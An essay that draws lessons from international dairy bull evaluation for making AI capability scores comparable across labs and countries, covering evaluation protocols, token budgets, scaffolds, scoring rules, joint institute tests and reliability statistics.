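# Making AI evaluations comparable across labs and countries: lessons from international dairy bull evaluation

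## What bull and AI evaluations measure, and why their scores do not transfer

Sire evaluation estimates a dairy bull's genetic merit, mainly from his daughters' records. Countries with large dairy herds generally run their own evaluations and publish a score for each bull on each trait, such as milk yield, protein yield or fertility. Farmers use these scores to decide whose semen to buy. Frozen semen is easy to ship across borders, so farmers often want to know how a bull with a foreign score would perform in their own country. AI evaluation tests artificial intelligence models on sets of tasks to estimate what they can do. Developers, government institutes and independent groups each test models in their own way, so readers have a similar difficulty comparing scores from different reports.

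Dairy breeders have worked on this problem for about half a century and have run a routine international service since the mid-1990s. AI institutes began to organise across countries only in 2024. Nobody seems to have published work applying the breeders' methods to AI testing, so the parallels drawn here are inferences from two separate literatures, and some are weak.

### How evaluators score a bull

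A bull gives no milk, so evaluators judge him by the milk records of his daughters, who each get half their genes from him. Evaluators adjust those records for the effects of farm and season, then credit him with whatever advantage his daughters still share.

A large part of evaluating a bull is removing the effect of the farms where his daughters are milked. Otherwise, a bull whose semen went mostly to well-run farms would look better than he is. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published its first national sire evaluations in 1936. It compared daughters with their own mothers, who had usually started producing milk some years earlier, perhaps on different feed. In 1962 the department switched to comparing daughters with their herdmates, which accounted better for differences in management. Since 1989 its model has used the family relationships among all cows and bulls at once.

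Luck also affects a bull's results. Each daughter gets a random half of her father's genes and the rest of her genes from her mother, so a handful of good daughters may mean little. Evaluators therefore shrink a bull's estimate toward the average when he has few records. How much they shrink it also depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between animals. Zarnecki, Jamrozik and Norman (1991), in *Comparison of Ten Friesian Strains in Poland for Yield Traits*, assumed a heritability of 0.25 for milk in a cow's first lactation (the months of milking after her first calf). If a bull's daughters gave 500 kg more than their herdmates, evaluators using that value and the standard formula would credit him with about 200 kg of the difference if he had ten daughters, and about 435 kg if he had a hundred. In this simple case the credited fractions,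 0.40 and 0.87, are also his reliability, meaning the squared correlation between estimated and true merit.

The published estimate is the bull's breeding value, or proof. Some countries publish half of this value, because a calf inherits half. The Irish Cattle Breeding Federation (ICBF) calls this half the predicted transmitting ability (PTA) in *Dairy Evaluation Results* (2026). In an average environment, the daughters of a bull with a PTA of +10 kg for fat should yield 10 kg more fat than the base population.

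Every score is a difference from a zero point, called the base. The size and meaning of one unit is called the scale. In cattle, the base is a real group of cows. Ireland uses cows born in 2015 and reports yields in kilograms, while the United States uses cows born in 2020 and reports them in pounds.

Evaluators also reset the zero point of the scale from time to time, as breeding improves the herd. When Ireland did so in September 2025, every animal's Economic Breeding Index (a profit figure in euros) fell by €97, so the ranking stayed the same. The American change in April 2025 was more complicated because the correction for inbreeding changed too. *2025 Genetic Base Change* (2025), from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which now runs the US evaluations, describes a Holstein bull whose milk score fell from 977 pounds to 371. His raw genetic value dropped by 744 pounds, but the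 change in the inbreeding correction added back 138.

### How evaluators score an AI model

An AI evaluation starts from a set of items, which are individual questions or tasks. One of the mathematics tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses has 58 competition problems; one of its hacking tests has 285 challenges. Everything else that the evaluator fixes is the protocol, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) defines as the full set of procedures carried out in an evaluation. The main choices are these:

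- The prompt, meaning the instructions around each item.
- The tools and the scaffolding. For longer tasks a model runs as an agent, in a loop, and a program around it passes its commands to a computer and feeds back the results.
- The token budget. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the budget caps how many it may use before the evaluator stops the run.
- The scoring: what counts as success, who or what grades it (often another AI model), and how several attempts at one item combine into a result.

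CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how many small decisions testing a model involves. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make it up. CAISI ran it on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, in a reduced-precision version that Z.ai seemed to serve to users. It then reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests to check for configuration errors. For mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a statement of confidence. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

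Even percentage scores mean different things on different tests, so a score of 40 on one isn't equivalent to a 40 on another. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, CAISI reports the share of questions answered correctly. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it reports the highest share of hidden checks that the rewritten program passes.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to measure typical or best performance. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of discussions among government institutes, accepts either, depending on the objective. For typical performance, the evaluator imitates ordinary use and reports something like an average. For best performance, the evaluator tries different prompts and settings until the model does as well as it can, a process called elicitation. The Network advises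 tuning on items that don't count toward the final score, because the tuning can otherwise fit the quirks of the test.

This choice affects which version of a model is scored. CAISI wanted to measure maximal capability, so for its capability tests it used versions of three leading US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which the public cannot use. Bull evaluation has no real counterpart, because a breeding value always predicts how average daughters will perform in average conditions. Nobody publishes estimates of what a bull's daughters could do under intensive expert management.

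AI developers nearly always publish evaluation results for their own models. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests both American and foreign models and focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a similar focus. They sometimes work together, as they did in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Other countries with government institutes include Japan, Singapore, Canada and France. There are also independent groups such as METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

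### Reading one evaluator's score on another's scale

A German breeder in 1995 could not directly compare a home bull at +30 for protein with an American bull at +20, because the two countries' scores had different bases and scales. *Application of Contemporary Methods for the Use of International Data* (Banos and Sigurdsson, 1996) estimates formulas for converting American protein scores to European ones. The German equivalent is the American score times 0.64, plus 21.00, and the French equivalent is the American score times 0.88, plus 8.24. The multiplier is the ratio of the two scales, and the added number reflects the difference in base. The American bull is therefore worth 33.8 on the German scale, ahead of the home bull, and 25.8 on the French.

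The mapping is only an estimate. Those equations assume that merit in America and merit in Germany are the same thing. When Banos and Sigurdsson instead used an estimated correlation of 0.90 between the two, the German equation gave the same American bull 28.4, which again ranks it below the home bull.

In AI evaluations, changing only the token budget can greatly change a model's score. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) scores models on hacking tasks by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. If one lab reported this model's horizon at the small budget and another lab reported a rival's horizon of 3 hours at the large one, the rival would look more than four times as capable,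 even though its horizon is about an hour shorter when both models have the large budget.

AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so no single multiplier would make scores from different budgets comparable. METR (2026) treats a score as a function of the money, time or tokens used, which seems right. A score is hard to interpret without its budget, much as a milk yield is without the number of days it covers.

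Smaller discrepancies occur even when the benchmark and one of the testers are the same. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in attacking web-browser software. Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 and Kimi K3 a score of 32. The first figure has a standard error of 0.9, so chance might explain the difference between GLM-5.2's two scores, though only just. Comparing Kimi K3's score from the joint assessment with GLM-5.2's from the earlier report gives a gap of almost 11 points, compared with 8 in the joint assessment alone.

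Sometimes scores differ because the evaluators chose different tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to one released about eight months earlier. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, so a configuration error probably doesn't explain the gap. V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private one that CAISI built. AISI judged that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. That estimate covers only cyber tasks, while CAISI's covers five domains, so both can be right, just as a bull can be average for milk and excellent for protein.

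### From frozen semen to the first international run

Large-scale imports of North American Holstein-Friesians into Europe began in the early 1970s, and early reports suggested that they gave more milk than European Friesians. Frozen semen and artificial insemination made the trade easy, and importers wanted to know which country's bulls to buy. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) tried to find out without using the countries' own bull scores. Ten countries donated semen for use on Polish state farms, where researchers would compare the offspring for milk, growth and profit (Mason, Stolzman and Hinks, *The FAO Project the Comparison of Cattle Strains*).

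The semen came from 388 young bulls with no daughters yet, most of them about average for their country. Between 1974 and 1976, the farms used it to inseminate 33,699 Polish cows in 70 herds. Zarnecki and colleagues later analysed three lactations of the daughters, comparing cows that calved in the same herd, year and season. In the first lactation, daughters of American bulls gave the most milk, followed by daughters of Canadian, Israeli and New Zealand bulls. Daughters of Polish bulls gave the least, 1,002 kg less than the American group.

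Even in a comparison this clean, the size of the differences depended on the statistical analysis. FAO's original analysis put the gap between the American and Polish groups at 622 kg. Zarnecki and colleagues ranked the groups in the same order but found a much larger gap, at least partly because their model accounted for farms having culled more of the Polish group after poor lactations.

The Polish trial's ranking also did not hold in Israel. An Israeli trial took the five strains that had done best in Poland and tested them in herds averaging over 8,000 kg of milk. New Zealand's cattle, fourth in Poland, came last of the five, 1,551 kg behind the Israeli strain. Part of the change may come from which bulls each country had to offer rather than from the environment, because the Israeli trial used semen from some of the top proven bulls and the Polish one used young, untested bulls.

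Such a trial was also slow. FAO's full account came out in 1988, fourteen years after the first inseminations. For routine use, breeders needed a way to make the existing national scores comparable. In 1983 the International Committee for Animal Recording (ICAR), the European Association for Animal Production and the International Dairy Federation jointly set up Interbull. ICAR's *Interbull Sub Committee* lists the obstacles to comparison as differences between countries in evaluation methods, breeding objectives and farming environment. Interbull became a permanent sub-committee of ICAR in 1988, and in 1991 it established the Interbull Centre at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences in Uppsala.

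The Centre computed its first international evaluations in August 1994, for Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The February 1995 run covered ten countries and five breeds. Nine of the countries supplied Holstein records, covering 57,077 bulls. Banos and Sigurdsson, who worked at the Centre, report that each bull received nine scores, one on the base and scale of each of the nine countries. A French farmer could read a Canadian bull's score as though the bull had been tested in France. The calculation still assumed that merit was the same thing in every country. The full method, multiple across-country evaluation (MACE), drops that assumption.

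AI testing is now at about the stage Interbull had reached in the 1980s. Nine countries and the European Union formed the Network in November 2024 under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In 2025 it ran a joint exercise in testing AI agents, mainly to study the methods rather than the models, because AISI reports that earlier rounds had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The Network finished its first best-practice document in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agreement among the institutes should make evaluations more comparable. The best-practice document covers how to run a test and what to record, but leaves out how to interpret the results, so AI testing doesn't yet have an equivalent of the nine-score table.

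### How far the correspondence goes

| Dairy cattle | AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Bull | A fixed version of a model | Mostly |
| Trait, such as protein yield | Capability, such as mathematics | Mostly, though capabilities have fuzzier edges |
| Daughter | Test item | Weak |
| National evaluation | An evaluator's protocol | Yes |
| Bull with daughters in two countries | Anchor model: one version that several evaluators test | Yes, and better than in cattle |
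| Pedigree | Model family | Weak |

A bull's daughters and an AI evaluation's items play the same statistical role. Each supplies one noisy piece of evidence, and having more of them makes the score more reliable. But each daughter has one father and carries his genes, whereas an item has no connection with any model, so evaluators can give it to all of them. This gives AI evaluators an advantage, because two of them can share items as well as models, while a cow can be milked in only one country at a time. The disadvantage is that somebody chose the items, and a developer may have trained its model on them, whereas daughters are close to a random sample of what a bull can pass on.

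The comparison is weakest for pedigree. A bull gets half his genes from each parent, so breeders can use a father's record to make a definite prediction about his son before the son has any daughters. Two models with the same family name may share most of their training or little of it, and outsiders often can't tell which. A predecessor's score is some evidence about a new model, but there is no known fraction for calculating how much.

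Anchor models give AI evaluation an advantage over bull evaluation, because two institutes that download the same open weights hold identical copies. A bull's daughters in two countries are different cows with different mothers, and farmers may give the daughters of an expensive foreign bull better care. The advantage holds only if the model is also served identically. The Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, through lower numerical precision or shorter limits on text. An outside evaluator may have no way to check this for a closed model behind a developer's own service.

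## Finding out why two evaluators' scores differ

Two evaluators' scores for one model can differ for five reasons. The scores may have different bases or scales. Chance may have favoured the model in one of the tests. The evaluators may have measured the same behaviour differently, for example because one marked an answer right and the other wrong. Or the model may really behave differently under the two sets of conditions. Checking these explanations in that order makes sense because the early checks need only the published reports, while the later ones need logs and sometimes new runs.

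### Base, scale and chance

A difference in base or scale is visible only when the evaluators have tested several of the same models. In these invented scores, two labs have tested the same three models.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Lab B, if only the base differs | 46 | 56 | 66 |
| Lab B, if the scale differs too | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Lab B, if something else differs | 55 | 47 | 62 |

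If only the base differs, Lab B's scores are Lab A's plus 6. If the scale differs too, they are 1.5 times Lab A's, minus 30. In the last row X and Y change places, which no formula of this kind can produce, so the cause must be chance, measurement or behaviour. With only one shared model, all three cases look alike. When scores are percentages, a difference in base shrinks near the top of the range, because a model that already scores 97% can't gain 6 points.

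Some of these differences have mundane causes, such as running fewer tasks or combining the results differently. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own AI tests, describes one case involving SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems. OpenAI ran only 477 of them on its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, CAISI reports the average score across tasks, while the test's owners combine the tasks in another way, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

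Chance affects a score in two ways. The model might answer the same question differently on another run, and the evaluator might have picked other questions. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) endorses the distinction. When two evaluators use the same questions, the chance involved in picking those questions is common to both scores. A standard error calculated from the number of questions includes this shared variation, so it tends to overstate how much the scores would differ by chance alone.

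Even so, a 5-point gap between two evaluators may be due to chance on a short test such as GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on this test with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated runs of a single set-up.

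### Biological and statistical interaction

Dairy breeders speak of genotype-by-environment interaction when the differences between animals change from one environment to another. The cause may be biological. For example, one bull's daughters may do well on grass in a mild climate, and another's on bought feed in a hot country. The cause may also be statistical, because countries record traits in different units, edit their data differently (such as by discarding different incomplete lactations) and fit different models. Different units change only the size of the differences between bulls, but different editing rules and models can change the ranking even when the cows' actual milk production doesn't change.

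The part of the difference due to statistical methods can be large. In the Polish strain trial, the second analysis widened the gap between the American and Polish groups by more than half.

National scores mix both kinds of interaction. Breeders measure how well two countries' scores agree with a genetic correlation, but they can't tell from a value below 1 whether climate or computing is responsible. An importing farmer doesn't need to know the cause, since he only wants to know how the bull would score at home. A country considering a change to its methods does need to know, because it can remove the statistical part but not the biological one.

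AI evaluators can make the same separation more easily. If they exchange stored outputs and each scores the other's, any difference between the two scores for the same outputs comes from scoring. Any gap that remains when one evaluator scores both sets comes from how the model produced its outputs, including the prompt, tools, budget and serving. The dairy equivalent would be to run one country's milk records through another country's model, but that requires sharing the raw records, which countries have been reluctant to do.

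Differences in scoring method alone can produce large gaps. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares ways of scoring ten models on cybersecurity tests. On one test, published rules for extracting a model's final answer gave scores up to 79.7 points apart on identical outputs. Scores also differed by up to 40.9 points depending on whether the model wrote out its answer or the evaluator picked the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Which of these two methods gave the higher score depended on the model, so no single correction can convert scores from one to the other. Both figures are the largest gaps, not typical ones. *Rollout Cards* (2026) documents an older case in which Meta's LLaMA-65B, with identical weights, had two reported scores 14.9 points apart on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

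### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, as a trial of joint testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used public tests that it knew were probably too easy, because it wanted to study the process rather than the model. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test. Some SQuAD2.0 questions can't be answered from the passage, which shows whether the model makes something up. SQuAD2.0 is scored with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the given answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave).

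| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the model's answer and in how much text they allowed for its reasoning. After they aligned both settings, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, or about 80 of the test's roughly 1,300 questions.

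The Network doesn't define its plus-or-minus figures, but they are probably single standard errors. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 1,300 questions, that gives 0.6 points for the British score and 0.5 for the American one, which match the published figures. If so, the 95% intervals are about twice as wide, at roughly 93.6–96.0 for the British score and 95.4–97.4 for the American one, and they overlap. Reading the published figures as full margins of error would instead give ranges of 94.2–95.4 and 95.9–96.9, which don't overlap.

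The remaining gap of 1.6 points may not be luck, even though the intervals overlap. It is about two standard errors if the two results are independent, and more surprising if both institutes used the same questions. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight worked examples, and their scores differed by 0.2 points. The British team seems to have used different examples, which might explain its lower score, but the institutes don't report testing this.

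The British and American scores on SQuAD2.0 are 9.4 points apart, about 19 standard errors, which is too large a gap to be chance. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and asked for reasoning, while the other two teams gave basic instructions, so the gap reflects a difference in method rather than a bug or other mistake. The American score measures roughly how well the model reads when someone has worked on the prompt, and the British score measures roughly how well it reads when nobody has.

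The three results also can't show which part of the prompting mattered. Singapore's run differed from Britain's mainly in its four examples, which may be worth about 4 points. America's differed from Britain's in both the instructions and the reasoning, so the effects of those two changes can't be separated. A fourth run with basic instructions and reasoning would have helped. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) has the same problem with questions on Indian financial regulation. It reports a retest of 11 models, all with an output limit of 512 tokens, in which some scores moved by several points. But five of the models had also changed provider or route since the first test, so the paper attributes the shifts to the whole configuration and not to the limit.

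A limit on output length can be a mistake or a deliberate choice. The limit that cut off Llama's reasoning on GSM8K was a mistake, because nobody wanted to measure how well it does arithmetic when it has to stop halfway. On a long hacking task, the budget is part of what is being measured, because real attackers have budgets too. A practical check is whether the evaluator would defend the setting after learning how it affected the score. If not, the evaluator should fix it and rerun the evaluation. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the setting and treat its effect on the score as a finding about the model.

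Debugging by comparison misses errors that all the evaluators share. The three institutes looked for errors because their scores disagreed, and a shared error would not have made them disagree. People are also tempted to stop looking once the scores match. The pilot's organisers discussed pre-registration, in which evaluators write down their methods before they see results. This would help with the temptation to stop early but not with a shared error.

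### Comparable scoring, adaptable prompting

The guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July 2026 makes a distinction similar to the one between the two pilot results. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, but prompts and settings may vary with the purpose. Evaluators should hold them constant to learn whether one prompt suits one model better than another, but may adapt them to learn what each model can do, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities.

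It seems right to fix the scoring first. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares two sources of disagreement on tests of harmful behaviour, the scorer and the set of prompts, by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Changing the scorer moved the estimated rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did. But the scorer's effect depended on the prompts. Scorers agreed more often on answers to specific, answerable prompts than on answers to prompts selected for toxicity, which tended to fall into grey areas.

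Evaluators can apply the same scorer to every model and still get misleading scores if the scorer is bad. For example, a rule that accepts answers in only one format penalises models that usually answer in another. That would be fair if the test were meant to measure how well models follow formatting instructions, but GSM8K is meant to measure mathematics. The Network asks evaluators to check automatic graders for bias and compare them with human judgements on a sample, which covers part of this problem.

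Adapting prompts makes the reported score less precise, because the items used for tuning can't count towards it. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score, though it adds that the absolute number of items matters more. On GPQA-Diamond, that split would leave between 40 and 60 questions for the reported score, and a standard error of about 6 points for a model that gets 77% right. Two institutes that each made their own split would also report on different questions, and so lose the advantage of sharing them. They would do better to agree on the split beforehand.

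The Network's guidance is meant to complement the NIST draft, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced the draft in January and invited comments until the end of March. The draft divides the work into choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance covers the first two and leaves out interpretation, so NIST's main addition is the third. Under the third, evaluators should consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and should limit their claims to what the test supports. The draft also warns that the statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment, and that either can shift results systematically. Two labs' scores could therefore differ for these reasons even if both labs report small standard errors.

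NIST also covers agents, which the Network mostly leaves out. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft for treating the scaffold, budget and stopping rule as protocol settings. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that CAISI considers internet access an especially important setting, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there.

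The draft lists the number of attempts per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want it to make several attempts a basic requirement. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. An agent with a 70% success rate may always fail the same 30% of tasks or fail different ones each time, and the total alone can't show which. Similarly, two evaluators whose totals agree may have found the same strengths and weaknesses or quite different ones that happen to add up to the same number, and only results for each item would show which.

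### CAISI's checks on its own scores

CAISI notes in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the scores it reports on SWE-Bench Verified "tend to be lower than those of other evaluators". It thinks the likely reasons are its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), its scaffold and its token budget. CAISI used a simple agent that comes with Inspect, a widely used testing program, and stopped each task at 500,000 "weighted" tokens, a unit it defines itself. The four models in the report scored between 73% and 81%.

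Adding a few points to all of CAISI's scores would make them comparable with another evaluator's only if the base were the sole difference, and it probably isn't. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-Bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and it considers weaker models more sensitive to the scaffold. If so, CAISI's plain agent lowers weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, and adding the same number to every score would leave the weak models' scores too low. Comparisons within CAISI's report are safer because CAISI controlled the scaffolds and budgets.

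Changing the scaffold often changes a model's score by more than the improvements that evaluators want to detect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a related test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Papers commonly present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful progress.

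CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running V4 Pro properly. The Network recommends this kind of check because faults in serving a model are common and hard to spot from a total score. When Epoch AI ran open models through various commercial providers, some answers came back empty or truncated. One provider never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same.

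Passing the check rules out little more than a large fault. V4 Pro scored 90% in CAISI's test, and with 198 questions the standard error is about 2 points, so a small loss of quality could go unnoticed. GPQA-Diamond is also a multiple-choice test, so it wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only an agent's use of tools. Epoch AI mentions that the Chinese company MiniMax found a 23-point difference in its model's score on tau-bench, a customer service simulation, depending on which programming interface the tester used. Reproducing one of the developer's agent scores would be a stronger check but a harder one, since the evaluator would also need the developer's scaffold and budget.

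Such checks can also introduce a bias. An evaluator who looks for errors only when their score is lower than the developer's will fix the errors that lower scores and keep the ones that raise them. Evaluators should investigate surprisingly high scores just as thoroughly.

### One protocol or several

If every evaluator used one protocol, many of these disagreements would not arise. Scores would share a base and a scale, and any remaining gap would come from chance or from faults in how a model was served. A shared protocol is the simplest solution for questions such as which of two models is better at repairing software under fixed conditions, and Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models.

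But a standard scaffold may underestimate what a model can do with better tools, as the two results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest. An institute worried about dangerous capabilities needs the higher figure. Epoch AI accepts that measuring frontier capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code, but warns that customising the scaffold for each model can amount to tuning for the test. If everyone used the same protocol, its faults would also affect everyone's results. The pilot teams found their parsing problem because three institutes had worked separately and got different answers.

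Dairy countries kept their own national methods, partly for non-scientific reasons, and Interbull works from the results. National bodies held the records and had concerns about privacy and control, so a single evaluation of all the world's raw data wasn't an option. Some neighbours with similar climates and farming do run joint evaluations. Denmark, Finland and Sweden share one, and Germany and Austria share another. Where countries use separate methods, part of the disagreement between them is statistical, which makes a bull's foreign record a weaker guide to his merit at home.

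Unlike cattle breeders, AI evaluators can run the same model again under another protocol. It would probably be best for each institute to keep the protocol that suits its purpose and also run a few models under a common one. Apart from chance variation, the gap between an institute's two scores for the same model would then directly measure the effect of its protocol. Long agent tasks are expensive, so testing under the common protocol would have to be limited.

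### What to record before adjusting any scores

None of this works if the reports leave out the settings, and they often do. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. The eight papers on agent tests averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed what the runs had cost. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the averages may be imprecise, but an outsider would struggle to work out why two scores differ from papers like these.

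The institutes agree that report templates help, though AISI notes that they haven't settled how flexible a template should be. For comparing scores, a fixed core seems necessary. The following list draws on the Network's guidance and on *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which sets out what a benchmark result should state, with additions for the failures that the pilot and Epoch AI ran into. Both evaluators should have these details on record before anyone fits a formula to their scores:

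- The exact model version, who served it and when, its numerical precision if known, and whether its safeguards were on.
- The version of the test, the items used, and any items left out or set aside for tuning.
- The full prompt, including the system prompt, any worked examples and the language.
- The temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the limit on output length, and the share of answers that hit that limit.
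- For agents, the scaffold and its version, the tools, internet access and the test environment.
- The budget in tokens, time or money, the rule for stopping, and how the evaluator counted. *Rollout Cards* describes three leaderboards from one organisation that list costs of $0, $8.46 and $14.41 for the same model on comparable tasks.
- The rule for extracting answers, the grader and its rubric, and the treatment of refusals, partial answers and technical errors.
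- The number of attempts per item and the way the evaluator combined them into a score.
- The number of items, what any plus-or-minus figure stands for, and which kinds of chance it includes.
- The code version, and the stored outputs and score for each item, so that another evaluator can score them again.

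## Stating how reliable each score is

Readers can learn little from even a fully documented score if they can't tell how much evidence supports it. Dairy breeders publish a single number for this, called reliability, beside every bull's proof.

### Deriving reliability from daughters

Suppose a bull has *n* daughters in different herds, each with one milk record already corrected for herd and season. If we scale the records to have a variance of 1, heritability, *h*², is the part of that variance due to genes. A daughter inherits half her father's breeding value, and halving a quantity quarters its variance, so differences between fathers contribute *h*²/4. Everything else that affects her record, including her mother's genes, which half of her father's genes she inherited, and chance, contributes 1 − *h*²/4.

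Averaging over *n* daughters leaves the father's contribution unchanged and divides the variance of everything else by *n*. Reliability is the father's share of the variance in these averages:

*R* = (*h*²/4) / [*h*²/4 + (1 − *h*²/4)/*n*] = *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *k* = (4 − *h*²)/*h*²

The constant *k* is the number of daughters that gives a reliability of one half. With a heritability of 0.30, *k* is 12.3, so 20 daughters give a reliability of 0.62 and 100 give 0.89. Another 100 daughters would add only 0.05.

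Traits with low heritability need far more records to reach the same reliability. ICBF tells Irish farmers that a bull needs about 100 records to reach 90% reliability for carcass weight, but a few thousand for calving interval, the time between one calf and the next. By the formula, 90% reliability requires 9*k* records, so these figures imply a heritability of roughly 0.33 for carcass weight and 0.01 for calving interval.

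### Reliability and confidence intervals

Reliability has no units, so converting it to a confidence interval in the units of the score requires knowing how much true merit varies between bulls. If true merit has a standard deviation of σ and the reliability is *R*, the error in a bull's estimate has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − *R*). Cowsmo's *Two Ways to Look at Accuracy for Genomic Young Bulls* (2014) compares two Canadian bulls that both have a proof of +2,000 kg of milk. The bull with 70% reliability has a 90% range of ±680 kg, and the bull with 95% reliability has a 90% range of ±280 kg. The first range is 2.4 times as wide, as the formula predicts.

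A farmer should expect the same milk from both bulls' daughters, because evaluators have already shrunk each proof to allow for thin evidence. The bull with 70% reliability is a riskier choice but not a worse one. AI scores are usually raw percentages, so readers have to discount a surprisingly high score from a short test themselves.

The more useful measure depends on the decision. An interval suits a comparison with a fixed limit, such as a score above which a developer must add safeguards. Reliability suits ranking, because it accounts for how far apart the candidates are. An interval of ±5 points is narrow when models' scores range from 20 to 90, but too wide to rank models that all score between 70 and 75.

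A published reliability can be wrong, but breeders can check it. As a bull gets more daughters, his estimate changes, and the variance of these changes across many bulls should equal the rise in reliability times σ². If reliability rises from 0.70 to 0.95, for example, the changes should have a standard deviation of half of σ. VanRaden and O'Connell (2018), in *Validating Genomic Reliabilities and Gains from Phenotypic Updates*, found that the published reliabilities of young American bulls closely matched the results of such a check. These bulls had genomic evaluations, which predict merit from DNA before a bull has daughters. ICAR's guideline on dairy evaluation, *Section 09*, still warns that theoretical genomic reliabilities tend to be too high and tells countries to adjust them. AI evaluators could run a similar check by retesting models on new items and seeing whether the scores change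 about as much as their stated reliability implies.

### Publication limits and teams of bulls

Breeders have long withheld figures that rest on too little evidence. *First Report of the Study Group on Standards in AI Bull Evaluation* (here "AI" means artificial insemination), by Gaillard, Dommerholt and colleagues, surveyed 16 organisations in nine European countries and recommended publishing only reliable figures. ICAR now recommends that a randomly sampled young bull have the equivalent of at least 10 daughters before his evaluation becomes official, which gives a reliability of 45% when heritability is 0.30. New Zealand's Ranking of Active Sires requires a reliability of at least 70%, or about 33 daughters, according to DairyNZ's *Genetic reliability*. A stricter rule for a ranking seems sensible, since farmers buy from the top of it.

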